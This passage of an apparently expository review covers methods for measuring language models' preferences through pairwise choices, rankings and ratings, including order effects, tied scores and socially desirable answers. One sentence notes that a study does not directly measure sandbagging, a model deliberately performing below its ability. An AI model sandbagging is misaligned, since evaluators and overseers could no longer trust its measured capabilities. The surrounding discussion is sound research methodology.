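A is above B in three of these orders, and their probabilities add up to 62.5%. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same figure for a direct comparison of A and B, since 5/(5 + 3) is 62.5%. So if the assumptions hold, a researcher can put rankings and pairwise choices on the same scale.

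The main assumption is again Luce's choice axiom, that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. A language model writes a list one name at a time, much as the formula describes, but the names it has already written are part of its context and may influence the next one. For example, after listing three health charities it might pick an animal charity for variety, which the formula doesn't allow for.

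Fitting works as it does for pairs and can fail in the same way. For example, if a model puts the same charity first in every list, that charity's strength has no finite estimate. Turner and colleagues' software prevents this by adding made-up comparisons between the real entities and a hypothetical one, which also pulls the estimated strengths slightly towards each other.

### Missing, repeated and invented names

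A pairwise answer is usually either valid or obviously invalid, but a long ranking can be partly wrong because the model may skip a name, list one twice, or include one that wasn't in the prompt. Slama and colleagues matched each name in the answer to the original list, allowing up to 20% of the characters to differ so that names with typos or small variations still matched. They dropped invented names and kept only the first position of any repeated name. They repeated any query whose answer failed their checks, up to 100 times.

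Skipped names are harder to deal with because a name can be missing for different reasons. If the model forgot a charity, its absence gives no information about its rank. If the researcher asked only for the ten best, a missing charity ranks below all ten. The Plackett-Luce model can handle both cases, but the calculations differ. Suppose the model lists A and then B, and leaves out C. With the strengths above, this answer has a probability of 5/8, or 62.5%, if C is treated as forgotten, and 30% if C is treated as ranked last. A researcher who chooses the wrong treatment will overrate or underrate the entities the model tends to skip.

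A list can also be too long for a model to rank. Slama and colleagues had 72 entities, but the models couldn't process all of them in one query, so the researchers picked 36 at random and used those for every direct ranking. They kept the models' step-by-step reasoning as low as the settings allowed, and a model that could reason more before answering might handle a longer list.

To check that the models could handle 36 names, the researchers had them alphabetize the same names, both in pairs and as a whole list. The two alphabetical orders had a rank correlation of at least 0.999 for all five models, so the models could evidently sort a list of this length almost perfectly when the criterion was clear. Their alphabetical orders were almost unrelated to their preference orders, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.09, so the models weren't simply alphabetizing when asked which entities were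 best.

### Rating one entity at a time

If each rating question is in a fresh session, the other entities can't affect the answer. The simplest way to get a stable score is to ask the same question several times and average the ratings.

If the researcher can see the model's token probabilities, a single query can replace the repeated samples. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, multiply each score by the probability of its token, add up the results, and divide by the total probability of all the score tokens:

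score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s).

The division is needed because the model may assign some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. Here are two invented charities with the same most likely rating.

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Other tokens | Most likely rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 5% | 20% | 70% | 0% | 5% | 8 | 7.30/0.95 = 7.68 |
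| Charity B | 0% | 0% | 60% | 35% | 5% | 8 | 7.95/0.95 = 8.37 |

Recording only the most likely answer would produce a tie, but the weighted rating puts B ahead. The weighted rating equals the mean that samples at a temperature of 1 would approach as their number grew, excluding answers that aren't scores. For charity A, the mean of 20 samples would have a standard error of about 0.13.

This method has practical limits. Licht and colleagues used a scale that stops at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. They also didn't let the models reason before answering, because earlier work had found that reasoning can sharply narrow the spread of probabilities over the scores. For many commercial models, few or no token probabilities are available. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens, at least one score was missing for more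 than 90% of texts. The missing scores must each have had a probability below 5%, so the distortion may be small, but the method can't be used when a company hides every probability.

### Bunched scores and unclear scales

Even without bias, a coarse scale produces ties. If a model rates 72 entities from 1 to 10 and uses all ten scores as evenly as possible, 224 of the 2,556 pairs will be tied. If it uses only three of the scores, with 24 entities on each, 828 pairs will be tied, about a third of the total.

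Models often use only a few of the available scores. Licht and colleagues had Llama and Qwen models rate political texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was about the opposing candidate. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. A finer scale may not help, since models that rate from 0 to 100 often choose multiples of 5 or 10. This may be because round numbers are more common in training text. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times each.

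Weighting by token probabilities spreads the scores out only if the model gives substantial probability to more than one score. Llama 3.3 put so much probability on its top score that weighting made almost no difference. A smaller Llama model put less probability on its top score, and its weighted scores were smoother. Some newer models may concentrate probability even more than Llama 3.3, so researchers should check the spread of probabilities before using this method to break ties.

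The meaning of a given score is also unclear. The models in this study produced differently shaped score distributions for the same texts, and even models from the same family sometimes agreed poorly. If one model gives a charity 8 and another gives it 6, the second may have a lower opinion of the charity or may just give lower scores in general. Subtracting each model's average rating removes this general tendency, but it also removes any real difference in how favourably the models regard the whole set. Labels or worked examples can help define the scale, though Licht and colleagues found that choosing examples to illustrate particular scale points was not consistently better than choosing five at random.

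### Socially desirable answers

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, and language models can do the same. For example, a model might rate every charity highly because praise is polite. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured this effect in personality questionnaires and tested a comparison format designed to reduce it.

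The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable various personality statements are, on a scale from 1 to 9. As a check, the models also rated 100 adjectives, and these ratings correlated at 0.95 with published human ratings. The researchers then chose 60 statements and formed 30 pairs, each with two statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both scored 9. The gap within a pair was 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most.

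Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then answered as 50 invented people whose personalities the researchers had specified. Each model rated each of the 60 statements on a seven-point scale, and also judged which statement in each of the 30 pairs described the person better. It did both tasks twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The researchers estimated five personality traits from the answers and measured how far the instruction to impress moved each estimate in the desirable direction.

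When rating statements separately, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. The shifts were large, comparable to those of people told to fake a good impression. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, though still noticeable for some models. The pairs usually recovered the specified personalities somewhat less well than the ratings did, but for most models the correlation between the specified and estimated traits was still at least 0.5. The pairs may have done worse partly because the models gave only 30 comparisons, compared with 60 ratings.

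Okada and colleagues call their format forced choice, but its seven-point comparison scale has a midpoint for "about the same", so models aren't strictly forced to choose. The study also replaced ratings with comparisons and matched the options for desirability at the same time, so it doesn't show how much unmatched comparisons would have helped. In an unmatched comparison, such as one between a children's hospital and a tobacco company, a model can still pick the more respectable answer.

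Matching is harder to apply to attitudes towards entities. A researcher could pair charities with equally good reputations and see which ones the model favours, so that the model can't simply choose the one with the better reputation. But a model's prior may consist largely of what it has learned about reputation, in which case matching would remove most of the attitude the researcher set out to measure.

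### The debate in survey research

Survey researchers have argued since at least the 1970s about whether to have people rate their values or rank them. *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes an experiment on this question in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents considered 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. One randomly chosen group rated the importance of each quality on a five-point scale. The others picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. This procedure sorts the qualities into five levels without requiring a full ranking.

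Among the 973 parents in the analysis, the two methods gave almost the same average order, with a rank correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first in both. The methods differed on how the qualities were related. In the rankings, parents who favoured independence in children tended to value obedience and good manners less. In the ratings, parents who scored independence highly tended to score obedience and good manners highly too. The parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation between independence and conformity in the rankings, but only 27% in the ratings. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) likewise concluded from the 1980 data that the methods agree on the average order but not on the underlying structure.

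Both formats can create such patterns by themselves. Some people rate everything higher than others do, which makes ratings of different items correlate positively. In a ranking, the ranks always add up to the same total, so moving one item up forces another down. If the ranks of *n* items are otherwise random, the average correlation between two items is −1/(*n* − 1), which is about −0.08 for 13 items and −0.33 for four. If a researcher has many models rank four charities, the models that favour charity A could therefore tend to disfavour charity B, even if the two attitudes are unrelated.

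Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, traced the disagreement between ratings and rankings to respondents who avoid difficult choices by rating everything as equally desirable. When they removed these respondents, the rating results resembled those usually found with rankings. They took this as a sign that ranking may be the better method, since it doesn't let people avoid the choice.

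But some people may give equal ratings because they value things equally, and a ranking makes them invent a difference. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same participants both rank and rate 42 values, then used the results to predict their views on controversial issues and on the ethics of various behaviours. Across 36 such relationships, ratings predicted better than rankings overall. They also tended to predict better among participants who made few or moderately many distinctions in their ratings. If those participants had just been avoiding hard choices, we would expect the opposite. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a Kind*, also gave the same people both formats, for work values, and found the results more similar than researchers often think.

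This literature doesn't settle which format is better, but it suggests that average orders are more robust than comparisons between respondents. The same may hold for language models. For example, two models could rank countries in much the same order while one rates all of them two points higher. Researchers can also use token probabilities to investigate equal ratings from models, which they can't do with people. If two charities both get an 8 but their token probabilities differ, the model distinguishes between them despite giving them the same score.

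### Finding out whether a model dislikes everything

Rankings, like pairwise scales, have no natural zero, so a model that regards four tobacco companies as harmful still has to put one of them first. Ratings of 2, 2, 1 and 1 would show the dislike, if the researcher has labelled the scale so that low scores mean disapproval rather than weak approval.

A ranking can also show whether the model regards a company as harmful on balance, if the researcher adds a neutral anchor such as "a company that does neither good nor harm". Companies ranked below the anchor are the ones the model regards as harmful. The same method works for pairwise comparisons, where the anchor's latent score can serve as the zero point. Both uses depend on the model treating the anchor as neutral, which isn't guaranteed, because it is strange to compare a hypothetical company with real ones. A researcher could test this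 by wording the anchor in several ways and checking whether the versions get roughly the same rank or score.

### What each format costs

Licht and colleagues point out that the number of rating questions grows in proportion to the number of items, unlike the number of pairs. Rating 72 entities once each takes 72 questions, whereas comparing every pair once takes 2,556.

| Format | Queries | Entity names in the prompts |
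|---|---|---|
| All pairs, five times each | 12,780 | 25,560 |
| Ratings, five times each | 360 | 360 |
| Ratings weighted by token probabilities, once each | 72 | 72 |
| Ranking of the whole list, five times | 5 | 360 |
| Rankings of eight lists of nine names, three rounds | 24 | 216 |

The whole-list row is hypothetical for the models that Slama and colleagues tested, since their five rankings covered only 36 of the entities.

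Companies charge by the token, so the price doesn't depend only on the number of queries. A ranking query is longer than a pairwise one and has a longer answer. But each query also repeats the instructions, which are often much longer than the names, so thousands of short queries are still expensive. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that people, by contrast, take about three times as long on ranking tasks as on similar rating tasks.

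### Ranking short lists

The last row of the table is a compromise between pairs and full rankings. The researcher splits the entities into short lists, has the language model rank each list, then forms new lists and repeats. The regrouping is needed to place all the entities on one scale. A ranking of nine names implies 36 pairwise results. The researcher can fit a Bradley-Terry model to these implied results, or a Plackett-Luce model to the short rankings.

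In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) tested this idea in a simulation. They created sets of 1,000 items with hidden scores between 1 and 1,000. Their simulated judge was right about 80% of the time when two items were 90 points apart, and at most 99% of the time at any distance. In some runs, it also consistently overrated or underrated particular items. They then compared the order recovered from the judge's answers with the order of the hidden scores.

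| | Short lists of ten | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 24 |
| Queries | 300 | 12,000 |
| Cost as Haak and Schaer count it | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Pairwise results, direct or implied | 13,500 | 12,000 |
| Rank correlation with the hidden order | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Haak and Schaer count a list of ten as five pairwise queries because its prompt is longer. By that measure, the short lists took an eighth as many queries as the pairwise method. Without the weighting, they took a fortieth as many. The pairwise method was itself already far smaller than a full comparison, since its 24 rounds covered only about 2% of the 499,500 possible pairs among the 1,000 items.

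The two methods also produced similar numbers of pairwise results, which helps explain why they were about equally accurate. Haak and Schaer found that implied results were less informative than the same number of direct ones across all the settings they tried. This makes sense because the 45 results from a list of ten all come from one answer and can't contradict each other. A researcher who treats them as 45 independent answers will be too confident in the fitted scores.

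Short lists scored best when Haak and Schaer combined accuracy and cost into a single score. They say the score gives slightly more weight to accuracy, but their formula weights accuracy at 0.4 and cost at 0.6. The weighting doesn't affect the comparison with the 24 rounds of pairs, because the short lists were both cheaper and slightly more accurate. It could affect how the short lists rank against more accurate but more expensive methods.

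Haak and Schaer also tried the method on a real task, because a simulated judge doesn't lose its place in a list or invent names as a real model can. They had GPT-5 nano, a small model, judge which of 3,673 sentences from news articles were more biased, and used the resulting scores to classify each sentence as biased or not. With Bradley-Terry scores, the classifications matched expert labels for 79.6% of the sentences after 24 rounds of pairs and 78.4% after three rounds of short lists. This is encouraging, but each sentence contains the evidence the model needs to judge it. A model ranking bare names has only its priors to rely on, and the other names on the list may influence the result more.

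## Do the methods give the same answer?

Leibo and colleagues expected pairwise choices and full rankings to disagree in practice. The most direct test for attitudes to entities is the first experiment by Slama and colleagues, who gave five models the same entities in both formats. The two formats produced close but not identical orders. Studies that compare pairwise choices with numerical answers have found larger disagreements, though mostly in smaller or older models and on questions of fact or interpretation.

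### Pairs compared with a full ranking

Slama and colleagues tested five leading models from two companies. They don't name the models or the entities, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. The 72 entities are all of one type but vary in topic and kind of work. They kept the temperature at 1 and limited step-by-step reasoning because they wanted automatic answers rather than deliberated ones. They registered this part of the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick an analysis after seeing the results.

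Each pair appeared five times, three with the names in one order and two with the names reversed. For the 36 entities that the models also ranked directly, the researchers compared the order by batch Elo with the order by median rank across five rankings. Spearman's rho was 0.92 for three of the models and 0.91 for the other two.

The two formats may have agreed more closely because both prompts ask about doing good. News reports and reviews often discuss how much good an organisation does, so the answers in both formats could reflect the same widely repeated opinions. The correlation might have been lower if the prompts had asked about liking.

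The prompts also differ slightly. In the pairwise prompt, the model picks the entity with the "most positive impact", while in the ranking prompt it orders entities down to the one that "does the least amount of good". An organisation that does a lot of good and a lot of harm could lose most of its pairwise comparisons and still rank fairly high.

Sorting errors alone can't explain the gap between 0.91 and 1, because the two formats correlated at 0.999 or better in the alphabetical control. With 36 names, a correlation of 0.999 means about four pairs of neighbours have swapped places.

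But alphabetical order has no near-ties, so the control doesn't show how much of the gap comes from near-equal entities swapping places between samples. To find out, a researcher could run each format twice and correlate its two runs. Under the standard correction for noisy measurements, the highest correlation to expect between two formats is the square root of the product of their run-to-run correlations. The two cases below are invented.

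| Pairwise questions, run twice | Rankings, run twice | Highest correlation to expect between formats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.88 | √(0.98 × 0.88) = 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | √(0.99 × 0.98) = 0.98 |

In the top row, an observed correlation of 0.92 would mean that the formats agree almost as well as they could, while in the bottom row it would mean that the format itself changes the order. Slama and colleagues report only the correlation between formats, so either could be true. The rankings are probably noisier than the pairwise scores, because each entity's median rank rests on five answers and its pairwise score on 355.

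Slama and colleagues later published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2026). In the revised abstract, they report the same agreement between formats for all five models. They mainly changed the framing, and now state that the study doesn't directly measure *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

### What a correlation of 0.91 can hide

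For 36 entities, a rho of 0.91 means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 700, so an entity's rank typically differs by a little over four places (root mean square). Very different patterns of disagreement can produce roughly this total, as the invented examples below show.

| How the second order differs from the first | Pairs that change order (of 630) | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
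| Every pair of neighbours swaps (1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th, and so on) | 18 | 0.995 |
| In each block of nine, the top four drop below the other five | 80 | 0.91 |
| The top 12 come out in reverse order | 66 | 0.93 |
| The top entity drops to 26th | 25 | 0.92 |

Swaps between immediate neighbours barely affect the correlation, so they can't explain a value of 0.91 by themselves, but swaps between entities a few places apart can. These swaps would be fairly harmless for a study of broad patterns, such as whether a model favours health charities over arts charities.

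Errors at the top are more serious, because many users only want to know which charity is best. In the third example, the two formats disagree about every pair among the top 12, yet the correlation is still slightly higher than the ones Slama and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that this happened with their models, but the correlation alone can't rule it out. A researcher who cares about the top of the list should also report how many entities appear in the top five under both formats.

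The correlation also depends on how varied the entities are. In the second example, the overall correlation is high because the blocks stay in the right order, but within any one block of nine, the correlation between the two orders is −0.5. So a correlation of 0.91 across a diverse list doesn't mean that the formats would agree about nine similar charities.

A bias that affects both formats won't lower the correlation. If a model places every American charity five ranks too high in both its choices and its lists, that error won't make the two orders differ. Slama and colleagues describe the two methods as independent. The queries were separate, but they used the same names, the same language and nearly the same question.

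Averaging can also hide disagreement. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several orderings often predicts a model's choices better than a single ordering does. Elo scores and median ranks both combine repeated answers, so they could agree closely even if few individual answers followed the combined order.

### Numbers compared with choices

Slama and colleagues didn't test ratings. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* makes a similar comparison on factual questions, whose answers can be checked. The study uses ten numerical attributes from the public database Wikidata, including river lengths, city populations, building heights and celebrities' follower counts. For most attributes, it covers about 1,000 well-known entities. It pairs each entity with one from the upper half of the list and one from the lower half, so that the questions range from near-ties to obvious differences.

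Ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered each pairwise question in 12 versions. Three wordings asked for the higher value and three for the lower, and each was used with the two entities in both orders. The models also gave a figure for each entity in response to three wordings, and the researchers kept the figure the model assigned the highest probability.

The study uses three measures. If a model estimates that the Danube is 2,800 km long and the Rhine 1,200 km, but then picks the Rhine as the longer river, its estimates contradict its comparison.

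- *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of choices that are correct. This choice is wrong.
- *Numerical accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the model's figures imply the correct order. These figures do, even though neither is exact.
- *Internal consistency* is the share of choices that match the model's own figures. This choice doesn't.

Since each pair has only two possible orders, a model's choice matches its figures only when both are right or both are wrong. If the figures were right for 85% of pairs and the choices for 60%, the two would conflict on at least 25% of pairs.

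The models' numerical answers were substantially more accurate than their pairwise choices, and internal consistency was surprisingly low. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Larger models chose more accurately, but not always because their numerical answers were better. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models, but their choices were less accurate than if they had chosen according to those numbers.

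Something other than the figures must therefore have influenced the choices. The study tests three possible shortcuts:

- the position of each name in the question
- fame, measured by page views
- how closely a name is associated with words such as "longest" or "shortest" in ordinary text

These are hard to separate in real data. Mount Everest is both the tallest mountain and one of the most famous, so a model that always picks the more famous mountain will often be right. The researchers therefore balanced the questions so that each shortcut gave the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other shortcuts and of whether the model's figures were right.

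They then divided the accuracy when a shortcut pointed to the right answer by the accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the shortcut had no effect, and a ratio of 1.2 could come from accuracies of 60% and 50%. Position was the strongest shortcut in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. For comparison, having the right figures gave a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest models.

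For the smallest models, a simple formula based only on these shortcuts predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. The largest models used their figures more selectively, tending to follow them when the two figures were far apart or close to the truth and to use the shortcuts when the figures were unreliable.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason step by step for up to 1,024 tokens raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and their internal consistency by about as much. This is less than one might expect, since a model could in principle recall both figures, compare them and never contradict itself. In a sample of the written reasoning, the models often appeared to settle on an answer before producing any figures, or produced figures that differed from the ones they gave when asked directly. Sometimes they skipped the reasoning altogether.

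The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, and the trend with size suggests that today's leading models contradict themselves less. According to the study, its findings also may not extend to attributes that aren't numerical. Still, fame is a plausible source of the shared bias described earlier. A model might favor well-known charities both when choosing between two and when ranking a list, and the two formats would then agree partly because both measure fame.

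### One claim in three formats

Models can give conflicting answers about a single claim when asked in different formats. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models descriptions of two businesses and the claim that business model A is better than business model B. The models judged this claim 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100.

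GPT-4o mini answered "no" almost every time in the yes-or-no format but leaned towards "yes" in the scale and probability formats. The o4-mini model was fairly consistent. The researchers converted the scale points and probabilities into yes or no, using cutoffs they had fixed in advance, and found low agreement between formats.

Part of the conflict may arise because "no" covers both "B is better" and "they are equally good". A model with little preference between the businesses could reasonably answer "no" and give a probability near 50. That doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's answers, because its probabilities leaned towards A.

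Changing the format also changes the wording, which has its own effect on the results. Camuffo and colleagues asked which of the two businesses was more likely to succeed, using several phrasings meant to be equivalent. Results from the version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. A researcher who uses only one wording per format therefore can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the format or the wording. These tests involved a single pair of businesses, so they show that such conflicts happen but not how common they are.

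### Which format is closer to human judgements?

Several studies test the methods against human judgements. Licht and colleagues did this for three sets of political texts: 334 survey answers about immigration, 935 campaign advertisements and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. Human workers had already compared pairs of texts within each set, judging which survey answer showed more fear of immigration, which advertisement was more negative about an opponent, or which statement was more like political grandstanding. Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices to put the texts in order, then tested how well language models could reproduce that order.

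Pairwise comparison did better than asking a model for a score from 1 to 9. But when the researchers weighted the scores by their token probabilities, ratings did at least as well as pairwise comparison. The table shows the rank correlations with the human order for four of the models, each given five worked examples first.

| Model | Fear of immigration: pairs / ratings | Negative advertisements: pairs / ratings | Grandstanding: pairs / ratings |
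|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.66 |

Ratings did well even though the human standard came from pairwise comparisons, which could have favoured the pairwise format. The result depended heavily on how the researchers extracted ratings from the model. A study of the same model that recorded only the most likely score could reach the opposite conclusion.

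The format that ordered texts more accurately didn't always measure the distances between them more accurately. On grandstanding, Qwen-2.5-72B's ratings gave a more accurate order than its pairwise choices, but the ratings had a typical error in position of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the pairwise choices. Licht and colleagues also found that Llama-3.3-70B ordered the advertisements well even though its scores were bunched together. So a high rank correlation doesn't show that the gaps between ratings are accurate.

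Human judgements are an imperfect standard, because people's answers also depend on the format. For the advertisements, the order from the workers' comparisons correlated at 0.85 with experts' direct ratings. The ratings from Qwen-2.5-72B correlated at 0.91 with the workers' order and 0.90 with the experts' ratings, so the model matched each human scale better than the two matched each other. Licht and colleagues also checked pairs of immigration texts that the models and the human scale had put in clearly different orders. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged a sample of these pairs and agreed with the model in most cases.

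Pairwise comparison performed best in Shi, Liu and colleagues' (2026) study of emotional reactions to news, *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*. British participants had rated Facebook news posts on seven-point scales for how activated (*arousal*), in control (*dominance*) and positive (*valence*) they felt.

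GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received a screenshot of a post and a profile of the participant. In the direct format, they predicted the participant's rating. In the pairwise format, they judged which of two posts the same person would rate higher, or which of two people would rate the same post higher. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores. The table shows how often each method put two reactions in the same order as the human ratings.

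| Model and format | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 68.3% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise | 70.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct | 68.5% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% |

Pairwise comparison improved predictions of dominance most, by about four points, and made almost no difference to Gemini's predictions of valence. Shi and colleagues also report gains of up to 5.6 points for a vote among five models, but that figure includes the benefit of pooling models as well as the effect of the change of format.

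The comparison favoured the pairwise format in two ways. Each model made 232,009 pairwise comparisons but only 4,926 direct scores, about 47 times fewer. Ties also counted as half right, and whole-number scores from 1 to 7 tie often. Suppose direct scores tie on 25% of pairs and are right on 75% of the rest. Their accuracy would be 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 50% = 68.75%. A method that gave the same answers but broke the ties, getting 55% of them right, would reach 70%. A gain of one or two points could therefore come entirely from a finer scale. Shi and colleagues didn't weight the direct scores by token probabilities in this comparison, so their result doesn't conflict with what Licht and colleagues found.

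### Why accuracy doesn't settle the question for attitudes

A model's attitude to a charity can't be checked against an independent value, as an estimate of a river's length or a prediction of a participant's recorded rating of a news post can. If a model gives a greater length for the Danube than for the Rhine but picks the Rhine as the longer river, a map shows which answer is wrong. But neither answer has to be wrong when a model rates charity A above charity B and then picks B when asked to choose. The model would then favour A for a user who asks for scores and B for one who asks for a recommendation.

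Agreement with people isn't the right standard for attitudes either. A model might favour charities that few people would choose, and a good measurement should reveal that. If one format's results look more like public opinion, that could be because the format prompted the model to predict what people think. The studies with outside standards can still reveal technical problems, such as tied scores and shortcuts based on fame, which can also distort measurements of attitudes. But they can't show which format measures a model's prior more accurately. For that, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the answers stay the same when the wording changes and whether they predict the advice the model later gives.

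## How much does the order of the options matter?

If a model picks whichever charity is named first, it will answer "A" to "A or B?" and "B" to "B or A?". These answers conflict, and the order carries no information about either charity. Such conflicts can be common. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models pick the better of two news summaries, for 1,200 pairs, each shown in both orders. When forced to choose, the models changed their pick with the order for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. These summaries were closely matched, so the rates would probably be lower for entities that differ more.

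Asking in both orders is called *counterbalancing*. Researchers can use it to average out order effects or to measure them, but the two uses can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Position and label

A model can favour an option because of its position in the prompt, such as first, or its label, such as "1". Labels can matter because the model answers by producing one, and some labels are likelier tokens than others regardless of the question.

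Suppose a prompt lists two charities under the labels "1" and "2". The model chooses charity A 90% of the time when A is first and labelled "1", and 30% of the time when A is second and labelled "2". Swapping the charities changed both A's position and its label, so either could have caused the drop. To find out which, the researcher also has to ask with the first charity labelled "2" and the second labelled "1".

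| Layout | A's share if only place matters | A's share if only the label matters |
|---|---|---|
| A first, labelled "1" | 90% | 90% |
| A second, labelled "2" | 30% | 30% |
| A first, labelled "2" | 90% | 30% |
| A second, labelled "1" | 30% | 90% |

Licht and colleagues swapped the labels and reversed the order independently, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a label from the effect of its position. Chawla and colleagues gave the items random identifiers, which averages out label preferences without measuring them. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer to each of four places but kept the letters fixed. Some models avoided option D, but this design can't show whether they avoided the letter or the last place.

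Both an option's label and its position can affect a model's choice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on multiple-choice exams in which labels mattered more than positions. Removing the letters reduced GPT-3.5's imbalance between options from 5.5 to 1.0 on the measure used there, while moving the letters to different positions changed little. But in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), models given long numbered lists favoured early options even when the numbering was reversed.

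The position a model favours can also change with the rest of the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues put the news article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's position preference once and apply the same correction to every prompt.

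### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

To account for position, a researcher can add a term δ, the advantage of being first, to the Bradley-Terry log-odds:

log-odds of A when A is first = λ(A) − λ(B) + δ

log-odds of A when A is second = λ(A) − λ(B) − δ

If the labels always stay with the places, δ includes the effects of both.

In the example, 90% is odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.197, and 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or log-odds of −0.847. Half their sum is 0.675, which is a position-free preference for A of about 66%. Half their difference, δ, is 1.522. Being first therefore multiplies A's odds by about 4.6, and being second divides them by the same factor.

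The simple average of 90% and 30% is 60%, while averaging their log-odds gives 66%. The results differ because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is close to 0% or 100%. Starting from 66%, being listed first adds 24 percentage points, while being listed second subtracts 36.

If δ is the same in both orders, the average and the fitted model always put the same charity ahead, but the average understates its lead. When the position-free preference is 66%, the average is 60% if δ is 1.5 and 53% if δ is 3. A researcher who compares averages across models could therefore mistake greater sensitivity to order for weaker preferences.

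Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used the same correction. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks, and combined the log-odds from the two orders to cancel the position term. For the seven open-weight models, they read the log-odds from the scores for the answer tokens, so they didn't need repeated answers.

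A position term is easier to interpret when one of the options' features is a price. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, then repeated them with the rooms swapped. Dividing a model's position term by its price coefficient gives the discount that would have had the same effect as being listed first. This was about HK$960 for Llama 3.3 70B in the original order and HK$660 in the swapped order, compared with about HK$100 to HK$150 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the second room, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two runs.

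### When a model always picks the same place

A model that always picks the first option chooses A whenever A is first and never when A is second. Its average is 50%, the same as for a model that picks at random. The position term can't recover a preference from these answers, because if δ is large enough, the model will almost always pick the first option whether its position-free preference for A is 50% or 80%.

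In the hotel study, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, always chose the first room. Reusens and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, along with other small models whose choices they couldn't interpret. Larger models can also do this on particular questions, which is harder to notice.

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and asked each dilemma 20 times in each order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, although "B" meant a different option in each order. Averaged over both orders, it therefore chose each option 50% of the time. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed letters when the options swapped and chose the same option 93% of the time.

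The researchers call a dilemma *position-locked* if the model's majority answer is the same letter in both orders. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine of the 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18. If a model picked letters at random, the majorities would match about 34% of the time, or on about six dilemmas. (The figure would be 50% without ties, which don't count as locked.) Chance could therefore explain Sonnet's result but is unlikely to explain Opus's.

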